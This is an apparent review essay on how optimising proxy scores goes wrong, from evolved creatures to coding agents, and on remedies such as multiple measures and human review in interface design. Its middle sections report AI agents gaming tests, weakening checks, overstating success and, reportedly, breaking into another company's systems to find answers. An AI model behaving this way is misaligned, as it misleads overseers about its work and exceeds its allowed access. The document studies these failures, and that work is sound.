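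The formula from Aouad and colleagues suggests that the pressure applied, K, should grow in line with ln M, where M is the number of human comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, K is close to ln n − 1, so n should grow in proportion to M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing from about ten times as many candidates. The theory doesn't supply the constant of proportionality, which depends on how well preferences about one task carry over to another. The main experiments measured the height of the peak, so they give weaker evidence about its location.

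A team can also look for the peak directly. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system for computing platforms that run many training jobs at once. The system tracks a separate evaluation score for each job, stops the job after a set number of consecutive declines, and keeps the best version so far. This frees processors for other jobs.

Waiting for more declines in the evaluation score before stopping reduces false alarms but wastes more computing time after a real peak. Suppose quality has levelled off and only random noise moves the evaluation score. The chance that the next score is lower is one in two, and the chance that the next three each fall below the one before is one in 24. Waiting for three declines therefore avoids most false alarms at any given moment, but a long run has many chances to produce one. The version with the best evaluation score is also likely to be a little worse than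 it looks, because picking it is another case of the optimiser's curse. If the evaluation omits the same things as the score being optimised, both scores will keep rising while the design gets worse.

A team that stops optimising can resume if it collects new judgments. Gao and colleagues calculate the effect of dividing reinforcement learning into k equal rounds and training a new reward model on fresh data before each one. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, the final gold score would rise by βd ln k, or about 1.4βd with four rounds instead of one. The gain comes from reducing the β term, so the regressional part of the shortfall would remain. They didn't test the calculation, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short.

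## Specification gaming: meeting the score without its purpose

The curves from reward-model experiments show when optimisation starts to do harm on average. Another way to study the problem is to examine how a single output got its high score. AI researchers have collected many cases, from simulated creatures in the 1990s to coding agents in 2026, in which an output scored well without serving the purpose of the score. They call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

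### What counts as gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended. In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, which stacking would raise. The arm raised the underside by turning the block upside down instead of stacking it.

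*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, had already given a similar account of reward hacking. It gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach, because using more bleach ordinarily means more cleaning. The robot might pour the bleach down the drain. The paper attributes this case to Goodhart's law, one of six sources of reward hacking it lists. The others include imperfect sensors, bugs in complicated systems and agents that tamper with the reward.

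Over-optimisation is a trend in which raising the score further stops helping. Specification gaming concerns how a particular output gets its score, and it may take very little optimisation. A program that passes a sorting test by returning an empty list has gamed the test, even if it was the first program anyone tried. Conversely, the best-scoring of 1,000 layouts may rank first by luck, without gaming the score.

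An extreme design can score well because the score is inaccurate or because the objective is incomplete. A checkerboard's score is inaccurate, and building and loading one would show this. The enormous submarine in the maths game did keep children playing, and a test with new players would probably confirm it. Both fit Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, which covers simulator bugs as well as badly chosen goals, but better measurement would remove only the checkerboard. The 1.9 mm Cancel button probably has both faults.

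Researchers disagree about how much harm an output must do to count as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies the term only to optimisation that raises the proxy while making the true objective worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) requires only that the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward somewhere. Under this second definition, the best-scoring of 1,000 designs might count if it scored 4.6 but its true value was 2.3, even though choosing it was the right decision.

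*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If the agent can behave in any way, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. The definition is therefore too broad to predict whether optimising a proxy will do harm, because an optimiser may never find the harmful change.

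An unexpected solution can also be excellent. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, surprised experts and turned out to be pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego block and say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. This seems too pessimistic for Go, where the goal is to win the game. It is more convincing for a school floor plan or a web page, because people may change their minds about what they wanted after seeing something new.

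### Creatures that fell over and atoms that overlapped

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, the kind of program that rearranged the school. In several stories, designs had to be fixed more than once.

Peter Krcah wanted to breed virtual creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Typical results were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some creatures were tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as high as before, which looked like a great success until Krcah watched them. They had a heavy "head" on top of a long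 thin pole, and as they fell head first, the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

Karl Sims had run into much the same problem in 1994, when he rewarded creatures for their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved tall bodies and fell over. Sims fixed this by giving each creature time to settle before measuring its speed.

In another case, a team of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, based on a well-tested model of the forces between them. The program put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected the model, and the next results had very low energy but broke a different law of physics. They then ended the collaboration. Their model had presumably worked well for arrangements that chemists encounter.

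A design for a lens system shows the other kind of fault. It performed twice as well as two designs that an earlier study had identified as probably optimal, and it met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The requirements set no maximum thickness, and a better simulation of light would not have corrected that omission.

Specification gaming can help people find errors. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, which made him suspicious. The program was applying an enormous braking force, which was too large for the computer to store and sometimes counted as zero, so a landing that would have killed the pilot looked perfectly gentle. Feldt's experience contributed to the idea of deliberately using evolution to test software.

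These stories are poor evidence of how often gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 from 90 submissions, and a search that worked as its author intended would not have been interesting enough to include.

### Stronger agents and stranded cars

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested more systematically whether better optimisers exploit faulty rewards more. Their four simulations covered road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin doses for diabetes and the video game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each simulation, then trained agents on faulty proxies for it, nine in all. They repeated the training with neural networks of different sizes, with the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

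In one traffic simulation, the true reward depended on journey time, but the proxy used average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on a 3 km stretch of motorway and one more wants to join. If they make room for it, all 21 cars drive at 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds. If the extra car waits on the slip road for ten minutes, the others can drive at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. While it waits, the average speed of the 21 cars is 28.6 metres per second, which looks like an improvement. But the average journey takes 129 seconds, because the car that waited takes 700 seconds.

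The agent controlled the cars trying to join the main road. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop on the slip road. The change came abruptly at a certain network size, so it was hard to predict from the trend among smaller networks.

The type of fault in the proxy seemed to matter.

| Fault in the proxy | Example | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
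| Right quantities, wrong weights | penalises lane changes too little | 4 | 1 |
| Different quantities | speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Measures too small an area | speed only near the junction | 1 | 1 |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases and negatively correlated only for the speed proxy, so checking the correlation would have caught that fault but missed most of the others.

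Nine proxies are too few to establish which faults are most dangerous. Some of the harm also depends on what the researchers chose to call the true reward, though the three traffic failures are more clear-cut. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the goal to be the lowest expected cost for a patient with little money. A patient who cared more about safety would have preferred the larger network. In the pandemic simulation, the larger networks kept both hospital use and average restrictions low by acting early, and did worse only once the researchers counted the political cost.

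A poor proxy sometimes did no harm. In Riverraid, the true reward was the game score, but one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they also collected more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that kept their plane motionless at the start of the level, where nothing could kill it.

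### Faster code and better mathematics

Language models can now automate design work that used to need a programmer or a mathematician. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves small programs for graphics chips so that they do the same calculation in less time. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, outsiders could not verify the company's reported speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct answers.

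The objective was sensible, since a fast program is only useful if its answers are right. Once the correctness check stopped working, the search rewarded speed alone, and a program can be extremely fast if it skips the calculation. The newsletter Import AI (2025) wrote that the system had in effect graded its own work, but that some of the results were impressive. Neither account gives the share of programs that escaped the check.

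Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, reported a similar "cheating phenomenon" with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator keeps the ones that score best. AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the problem set-up. Some arose because the evaluator checked only a limited number of points for a condition that had to hold everywhere. For instance, if a curve must never go below zero and the evaluator checks 1,000 points, a curve that dips below zero between them will pass. A related weakness in engineers' simulations let checkerboards score well. Some evaluators also relied on cheap language models, which made mistakes that the search could exploit.

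The project still succeeded. Georgiev and colleagues tried 67 problems, matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. One problem is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction, in a space with finitely many points. AlphaEvolve found a slightly smaller set in three dimensions that works for infinitely many prime numbers. A second AI system proved the formula for its size, and a third turned the proof into a form that a computer could check line by line, so the result could not have depended on a loophole in the original evaluator.

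*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) argues that once the checker is correct, the search can try anything, and the mathematician's job is to make sure that the score reflects the intended mathematics. This is easier in mathematics than in most design work, because a set either contains a line in every direction or it doesn't, whereas nobody has a complete definition of a good web page. Even in mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes converged on trivial solutions, and that designing an evaluator to avoid them was key to finding anything new.

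### How often coding agents game their tests

Gaming is convenient to measure in software because automated tests provide a score and researchers can read what an agent did to pass them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7% of its attempts at one large set of tasks. On another set, RE-Bench, the rate was more than 43 times as high, which implies about 30%, and o3 gamed every run of one task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the agent could read the entire scoring program. But the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

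METR then added instructions to one of the RE-Bench tasks and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to game the task |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
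| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Asking for honest methods wasn't enough on this task, but the results don't show that asking backfires. With 20 runs per row, the differences amount to two or three runs and could easily be luck.

The Lego arm had no information about what stacking was for, but METR thinks o3 often understood what people wanted. After o3 produced a plan to game one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it consistently judged its shortcuts acceptable. METR knew of only one case of a human tester gaming a task like this, even though the testers were paid for high scores.

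Rogero also collects more recent figures from other evaluators.

| Measured by | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, February to March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of the MirrorCode tasks | tried to game about 80% of attempts |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | 63% of successful solutions retrieved a known answer |
| Transluce, August 2026 | recorded coding sessions with real users | nearly 2% had severe cases of overstating success or weakening checks |

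These percentages aren't comparable. Cursor's figure covers only successful solutions, and an AI model made the judgements. Transluce may have found a lower rate partly because it looked at everyday work rather than difficult tests, but it also counted only severe cases.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) tested whether agents look for an answer even when there is none to find. Eight models from Chinese companies worked on 20 problems from three large open-source projects, including the Linux operating system, with three runs per problem. Gui blocked the internet, removed later versions of the code and let the models read files but not change them. On 18 of the 20 problems, at least one model still searched for the finished solution in the project's history, on the internet or elsewhere on the computer. The two exceptions were among the easier problems.

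Gui chose problems hard enough to provoke this behaviour, so it is probably less common in ordinary use. Gui's definition of reward hacking is also debatable. It includes trying to download an existing fix, but not reproducing the same fix from memory. Many programmers would check whether somebody had already fixed a bug, and the study describes no instruction against it. Searching the whole computer for hidden tests is much harder to defend. METR decided to count cases where agents tried to read answers that they wrongly believed were available, but called the question "surprisingly ambiguous".

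Gui believes the models learned this shortcut in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. This is plausible, because training that rewards passing a test also rewards copying the answer, but the study covered only finished models.

Gui also ran Claude Opus 4.8 for comparison. The model's only flagged action was looking at installed packages while solving an installation problem, which Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem seen in earlier ones. This is hard to reconcile with Cursor's finding, five months earlier, that the same model had retrieved most of its successful solutions. Differences in the tasks, instructions or settings may explain the contrast. At the least, a model's clean record in one environment is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

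### Does greater capability make it better or worse?

Krakovna and colleagues argue that specifying the goal correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. The stranded cars support this. But those agents received no information about the goal except the proxy, while a language model can read a description of what people want. A stronger model may also be able to solve the problem as intended, and so rely less on loopholes.

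In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that combined those features. For example, the visible tests might check separately that a database can join two tables and that it can group results, while a hidden test does both in one query. They define reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, and the difference was smaller for stronger models.

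This definition includes ordinary incompetence. A weak programmer may write two features that work separately but fail together without trying to fool anyone, so it isn't surprising that weaker models had larger gaps. Some cases were unmistakably gaming, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) measures gaming more directly by scoring the same programs with two checkers, one with loopholes and one strict.

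In SpecBench, more searching didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings it widened the gap. The gap also grew with the size of the task. For every tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

ImpossibleBench is better suited to the question because its tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can't pass them honestly. Rogero reports that more capable models generally gamed it more, except for Claude models. Cursor found the same pattern in its own tests, except for GPT models. In *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, o3 gamed the most often of five models, but Claude Opus 4 gamed less often than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

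Gui's results are mixed even within families of models. On nine problems from the two projects other than Linux, leaving out the one about installation, Kimi K3 searched for the answer on three and the older Kimi K2.7 on none. GLM-5.3 also searched on three, but its lighter version, GLM-5.3 Flash, did so on five. Developers' training choices may well affect this behaviour more than capability does.

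Part of the disagreement could come from holding the task fixed. A stronger model may game a particular problem less because it can solve the problem, but people also give stronger models harder problems, and both Gui and METR saw more gaming on difficult work. If tasks get harder as fast as models improve, the overall rate of gaming may not fall.

The damage an optimiser can do depends on what it can reach, as well as how often it games the score. Duan and colleagues' layout program could only move and resize elements on a screen, so it could not alter the network that scored them. A coding agent can run its own programs and may get into systems its developers never meant it to reach. In July 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find the answers to a test.

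## Human review and multiple measures as remedies, 2019–2026

A team whose program can only rearrange a screen just has to avoid bad layouts or catch them in time. Interface researchers mostly recommend doing this by scoring each design on several measures and having people check the optimiser's output.

### Speed against accuracy

Suppose a team has tested four designs for reaching distant objects in virtual reality. For each design, it measured how long people took to touch a target and how far their virtual hand overshot it.

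| Design | Time | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 s | 2.0 cm |
| B | 1.2 s | 1.4 cm |
| C | 1.25 s | 1.6 cm |
| D | 1.3 s | 0.5 cm |

B is both faster and more accurate than C, so there is no reason to choose C on these two measures. The other three designs are Pareto optimal and form the Pareto front, because switching from one of them to a faster design means accepting more overshoot, and reducing overshoot means accepting a slower design. The team can choose a design from the front without first deciding how many centimetres of overshoot a tenth of a second is worth.

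The example simplifies a task that Chan, Dudley and colleagues gave to novice designers in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2022). Their program searched for the Pareto front using multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, which predicts both measures instead of a single score.

The program chooses the next test by comparing areas on a graph of time against overshoot. The team picks a reference point that is worse than anything it would accept, such as 1.6 seconds and 3 cm. Each tested design covers the rectangle between itself and that point, and the four designs together cover an area of 1.11. If an untried design took 1.1 seconds with 1 cm of overshoot, the area would grow to 1.25. One that took 1.5 seconds with 0.4 cm would add only 0.01, because design D is almost as accurate and much faster. The program averages the possible gains for each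 untried design and tests the one with the highest average. A bad result can't shrink the area, so the rule also favours designs whose results are hard to predict.

The front reflects only what the team measured. Suppose only C doesn't tire the arm. A team that looks only at the front will never see C, even though it might be the best of the four designs. Adding arm fatigue as a third measure would put C back on the front, but someone has to think of measuring it first.

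More measures also leave more designs to choose from. If the measures are unrelated, then of 100 designs, about 5 will be on the Pareto front with two measures, 14 with three and 44 with five. With five measures, the optimiser rules out only about half of the designs, and people have to choose among the rest.

### Weighted sums, limits and vetoes

A weighted sum avoids that choice by combining the measures into one score. If each centimetre of overshoot counts as a tenth of a second, A has the lowest total, and if it counts as three tenths, D does. No weight gives B the lowest total, although many people might prefer it as a compromise.

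A hard constraint would select B, the fastest design with less than 1.5 cm of overshoot. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (2025) applies a constraint to adverts, searching for the banner that designers like best among those that meet a minimum click-through rate. Exceeding that minimum doesn't improve a banner's ranking, so the optimiser doesn't sacrifice other qualities for extra clicks.

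Limits, however, tend to become targets. Manheim gives the example of a rule limiting the hours that airline crews may work. Once airlines had to log the hours, they tried to get their crews as close to the limit as possible, and some crews may now work more than before. An optimiser also treats a minimum size as a target, as it did with the Cancel button.

Companies that run online experiments often use guardrail metrics, which can block a change but can't count in its favour. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a typical rule, under which a company releases a change only if at least one success metric has clearly improved and every guardrail is "non-inferior", meaning that the data rule out a decline larger than a margin chosen beforehand.

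Each extra metric creates another chance of error. With five independent success metrics, each with a 5% chance of seeming to improve by luck, a useless change has a 23% chance of at least one apparent success. Guardrails can also block good changes. If a good change has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has only a 26% chance of passing one success test and five independent guardrails. To let 80% of good changes through, each test would need a pass rate of about 96%, which takes more users. The paper shows how to adjust the individual tests so that the overall rule meets the company's target error rates.

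A decline in a guardrail metric can trigger human review instead of an automatic veto. In *AgentX* (2026), AI agents propose and test changes to recommender systems. A severe decline in a guardrail blocks the change, a moderate one sends it to a human reviewer, and some metrics are only monitored. The agent also considers composite measures, so a decline in one guardrail doesn't necessarily block a change. This prevents noise from stopping good changes, but, as with a weighted sum, gains elsewhere can hide a real loss.

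A company can veto a design for harming an outcome only if it can measure that outcome in time. A guardrail metric for learning might have kept the enormous submarine out of the maths game, but the researchers could not measure learning quickly enough.

### Manheim's advice on choosing measures

Manheim argues for using several measures mainly because a score gives people a reason to neglect whatever it leaves out. If a school's score is half reading and half arithmetic, the school has a reason to cut science and art. Even a crude measure, such as hours spent in art classes, reduces that pressure. By the same reasoning, a rough score for blank space in a screen layout is probably better than none.

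Extra measures are much less useful if they can all fail in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't stop them from cheating, and it uses more lesson time. Molecule designers had a similar problem when a second scorer relied on the same list of fragments as the first.

Manheim recommends "pre-gaming" a metric before adopting it, which means imagining how somebody could score well without achieving the goal. Instead of relying on imagination, a team with an optimiser can run it with very few rules, see what it produces, and write the missing rules before anyone uses the results. Duan and colleagues did roughly this by accident when they loosened their constraints and got tiny buttons. Manheim warns against rules that dictate exactly how to reach the goal, since these also rule out better ways.

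Some of his other suggestions, such as keeping a metric secret or choosing its weights at random, are meant to stop people from gaming it. In automated design, a team can apply the idea of secrecy by leaving one measure out of the objective and using it only to check the results, so that the optimiser is not driven towards designs that exploit that measure's errors.

Manheim also suggests combining numerical measures with human judgement. Programmers who rate one another's work can penalise code written quickly and badly, which a count of finished tasks would reward. But rating takes working time, and people may try to impress the raters instead of doing good work.

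### What an average can hide

*Integrating Multi-Source Feedback in Computational Design* (Fernandes Junior, Langerak and colleagues, 2026) presents Muse, a tool that fits a separate statistical model to each source of feedback, such as a designer or a simulator. Muse combines the models' predictions in a weighted sum that the designer can adjust, and reports the variance of the predictions as a disagreement score. This score can separate designs that have the same average. If a chart's predicted scores are 0.9 out of 1 from the designer and 0.1 from the simulator, its average is 0.5, the same as for a chart with a predicted score of 0.5 from both, but the variance is 0.16 for the first chart and 0 for the second.

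The researchers demonstrated Muse by redesigning the on/off switch for reminders in a language-learning app. A student with design experience wanted a flat green style, a round knob and very rounded corners. The optimiser ran once with each combination of three sources: the student's choices, a language model's judgements and a formula that predicts which colours people like. Only the run using the student's choices alone produced a switch with everything the student wanted. The formula scored other colours higher, and the language model tended towards common interface patterns.

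Adding measures moved the design further from what one person wanted. Each combination was run once, so this is only an illustration, and the other sources might still be right about what most users would like.

In another test, the optimiser designed bar charts using only a simulator of where people look when they read a chart. The charts often did not use the colours in the brief, and their bars were very close together. The simulator's score depended on how much of the simulated reader's attention went to the relevant parts of the chart, so it did not reward following the brief.

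Fifteen designers then made one chart with the optimiser using only their own preferences and another with the simulator's score added. Their ratings of the two conditions didn't differ significantly. Several said the simulator gave them confidence, but many didn't understand what it measured, and one stopped early because it was slow. The study didn't measure whether the charts were better, so the extra confidence may not have been justified.

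### Measuring users instead of asking them

Dudley, Jacques and Kristensson (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Interface Feature Design with Bayesian Optimization*, used crowd workers to find good settings for an interface, but based the search on the workers' speed rather than their opinions of the design. The workers looked for a particular hotel on a map, such as one with three stars and three beds, by moving the cursor over 20 pins to see the details. The optimiser varied five settings, including the size of the pop-up box and how long it stayed open. In a control condition, the program picked the settings at random.

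Each batch had 20 people per condition, and each person did ten searches. After every search but the first, they said whether the latest design was better or worse than the previous one.

| Batch | Median time, optimised settings | Median time, random settings | "Better" with random settings | "Worse" with random settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8 s | 32.9 s | 39% | 28% |
| 2 | 21.5 s | 34.0 s | 36% | 32% |
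| 3 | 20.5 s | 31.1 s | 56% | 19% |
| 4 | 21.3 s | 34.1 s | 47% | 29% |
| 5 | 26.1 s | 29.6 s | 43% | 25% |

By the third batch, the optimiser had reduced the median time by a third. In a further test, a virtual-reality version of the task, the best batch was about a quarter faster than the first. In another, a search for virtual tools through a phone's camera, the best batch was about a fifth faster.

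Times rose again in the last batch because, as Dudley and colleagues explain, the program could by then predict results well in the good region and went back to testing settings where its predictions were uncertain. This isn't over-optimisation, and a team would keep the best design and ignore the later experiments.

The improvement is large, but it is measured against random settings, including some that no competent designer would choose. Eliminating bad designs is useful, but the researchers acknowledge that their method may have done only that, without finding an especially good one.

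The last two columns give a reason to doubt people's opinions of a design. Random settings don't tend to improve from one search to the next, so people should have chosen "better" and "worse" about equally often. Over the five batches, they chose "better" 44% of the time and "worse" 27%. Perhaps they preferred whatever they had used most recently, or felt more competent with practice and credited the design. In the virtual-reality version, they chose each answer 38% of the time, so the bias doesn't always appear.

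The ratings were more useful for deciding when to stop. "About the same" became the most common answer in the third batch of both experiments, after most of the improvement had happened. The researchers used this as their stopping rule in the phone-camera test. It worked, but one batch late, after the median time had risen slightly from 24.4 to 26.2 seconds.

### Designers who follow an optimiser

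Dudley and colleagues' crowd workers had no say in the design. In the study by Chan and colleagues, 40 novice designers tested the designs themselves and chose the final ones. They had to tune a technique that lets people in virtual reality touch things beyond their reach. The virtual hand follows the real one up to a distance D from the shoulder, and beyond that it moves further according to

virtual distance = real distance + k × (real distance − D)²

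The designers could adjust D, k, the strength of the controller's vibration, and the hand's distance from the target when the vibration started. Half used sliders and chose which designs to measure. The other half tested 40 designs proposed by the optimiser, touching 36 targets with each, and then picked three from the Pareto front, which contained only 3.3 designs on average.

| | By hand | With the optimiser |
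|---|---|---|
| Time to touch a target | 1,120 ms | 1,185 ms |
| Overshoot | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Time spent designing | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Designs formally measured | 12.5 | 40 |
| Mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Effort | 24.9 | 13.7 |
| Able to express ideas | 44.9 | 23.0 |

The difference in overshoot was statistically significant, but the difference in speed was not. Chan and colleagues conclude that the optimiser helped novices find better designs. Going by the averages alone, though, neither group did better on both measures. One designer who worked by hand said they had concentrated on speed, so the results may differ partly because people chose different compromises between speed and overshoot.

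Practice could also have contributed. People in the optimiser group touched 1,440 targets during formal measurements, compared with about 450 in the group that designed by hand, and the same people then tested the final designs. The group that designed by hand also tried out about 259 designs informally, so it is unclear how much the two groups' practice differed.

The optimiser helped people explore about one and a half times as much of the design space as designers working by hand, several of whom said they had spent most of their time fine-tuning or had got stuck.

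People in the optimiser group felt much less in control and felt much less ownership of the designs, though they were about equally satisfied with the results. Six wanted a way to tell the optimiser their ideas, especially when they disagreed with its proposals. One wanted a smaller gap between the vibration and the touch but had no way to ask for it. Two thought the AI should take responsibility for the outcome. That would be a problem if users are also supposed to catch the optimiser's mistakes, but nobody tested whether people who feel less responsible overlook more faults.

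Later tools are meant to give people more control. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) lets designers steer the optimiser in ordinary language, and *FontCraft* (2025) accepts text and other references and shows the history of the search. An instruction such as "keep the gap small" would in effect add a rule during the search.

### Are ratings proxies too?

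When a program optimises people's ratings, the ratings are proxies for what those people want, and how good a proxy they are depends on the goal. Someone adjusting the colours of a holiday photo mostly wants to like the result, so their opinion is close to the goal. Opinions are a less direct measure of whether a hotel map is quick to use, and in Dudley and colleagues' first experiment people reported improvement when there was none.

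People's standards may also change over time. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) studies people who score an AI agent as it learns a game, and suggests that they reward it for trying at first but later expect results. In two of the three games, similar behaviour clearly received different scores at different times. Changing standards could explain this, but careless scoring would produce much the same pattern.

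The way a program asks for opinions also affects the answers. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six ways of asking. The paper appeared in October 2026, although its first author notes that it dates from 2022. The researchers recruited 635 people online and kept the data from 360 who met their quality checks. Half of them guided an optimiser towards better summaries of news articles, and the other half towards better colours in photos. Each person used one of these methods, with 30 people per method in each task:

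- rate one result on a slider
- choose the better of two results
- rate several results on separate sliders
- rank several results without ties
- rank several results with ties allowed
- rank several results with ties allowed, and leave gaps to show how much better one is than another

Rating one result at a time needed more rounds than choosing between two or rating several. Ou and colleagues advise against it and recommend ranking with gaps. Their photo data support this recommendation, since ranking with gaps had the highest scores of the six methods. The evidence from summaries is much weaker, because ranking with gaps clearly beat only the single slider. They write that it also beat the other two kinds of ranking and the choice between two results, but their table shows no significant difference for the rankings and seems to put the choice between two ahead.

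People were not clearly more satisfied with the recommended method either. On a 100-point scale, ranking with gaps averaged 65 for summaries and 60 for photos, while choosing between two options averaged 69 and 58, and neither difference was significant. For the methods without ratings, the scores were the optimiser's own estimates of how much people liked the results, so they are weak evidence of how well it modelled their preferences.

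In the summary task, people's ratings rose and the summaries got shorter as the optimisation went on. But the summaries' overlap with a human-written summary, a common but rough measure of quality, didn't change significantly. The instructions asked for the shortest summary that kept the meaning, so the higher ratings may be justified. They may also have risen because people found it easier to notice that a summary was shorter than to check what it had left out.

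### Which remedy suits which fault

Researchers disagree about how much of this checking is necessary, partly because the remedies correct different faults.

| Remedy | Fault it can correct | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | badly chosen weights | more tests, and a choice at the end | wishes nobody measured |
| Limit or veto | damage to something people know they want | rejects some good designs | wishes nobody measured |
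| Second scorer | errors in the first scorer | more data | errors the two share |
| New test on users | luck, and errors in a formula or model | participants' time | anything the test doesn't record |
| Review during the search | wishes nobody wrote down | a designer's attention | faults people can't see |
| Repair afterwards | a few visible faults | work on every design | faults people can't see |

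Dudley and colleagues come closest to the view that a good objective is enough. They say their method needs no subjective tuning, and that the only real input is the range allowed for each setting. Measuring real users removes many of the errors a formula would make, but choosing the ranges still involves a good deal of human judgement. For the phone-camera test, the researchers chose them by trying out the interface themselves, which must have excluded some designs they could see were bad. When people have already done part of the review in this way, an objective can look sufficient on its own.

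Lomas and colleagues take the opposite view because they noticed some of their own goals only when the maths game violated them. Other evidence for this view is that designers wanted to instruct the optimiser once they disagreed with it. If people discover what they want during the search, no list of measures drawn up at the start can be complete, and somebody has to look at designs while the search is running.

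Current optimisers adapt poorly when people's preferences change. When Fernandes Junior and colleagues changed which design was best every ten steps, neither their method nor the standard one could keep up. Human attention is also scarce, but software can reduce how much is needed. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025) used software to filter out many obviously bad screens so that designers could concentrate on subtler faults.

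These two views can be reconciled, because once somebody discovers a wish, it can become a rule. A team that designs many similar screens should discover fewer new wishes over time. For a new kind of product, the list of rules will be short, so review matters more.

The most practical approach is to have a designer fix the result, as Duan and colleagues did with most of their layouts. For a single app this is probably the quickest remedy, since enlarging two buttons takes minutes and writing a formula for good taste could take years. But it becomes impractical when a program makes a different layout for every user. At 20 minutes each, repairing 10,000 layouts would take one designer about two years. A designer also can't repair a fault that isn't visible, such as the slower learning with larger targets in the maths game.
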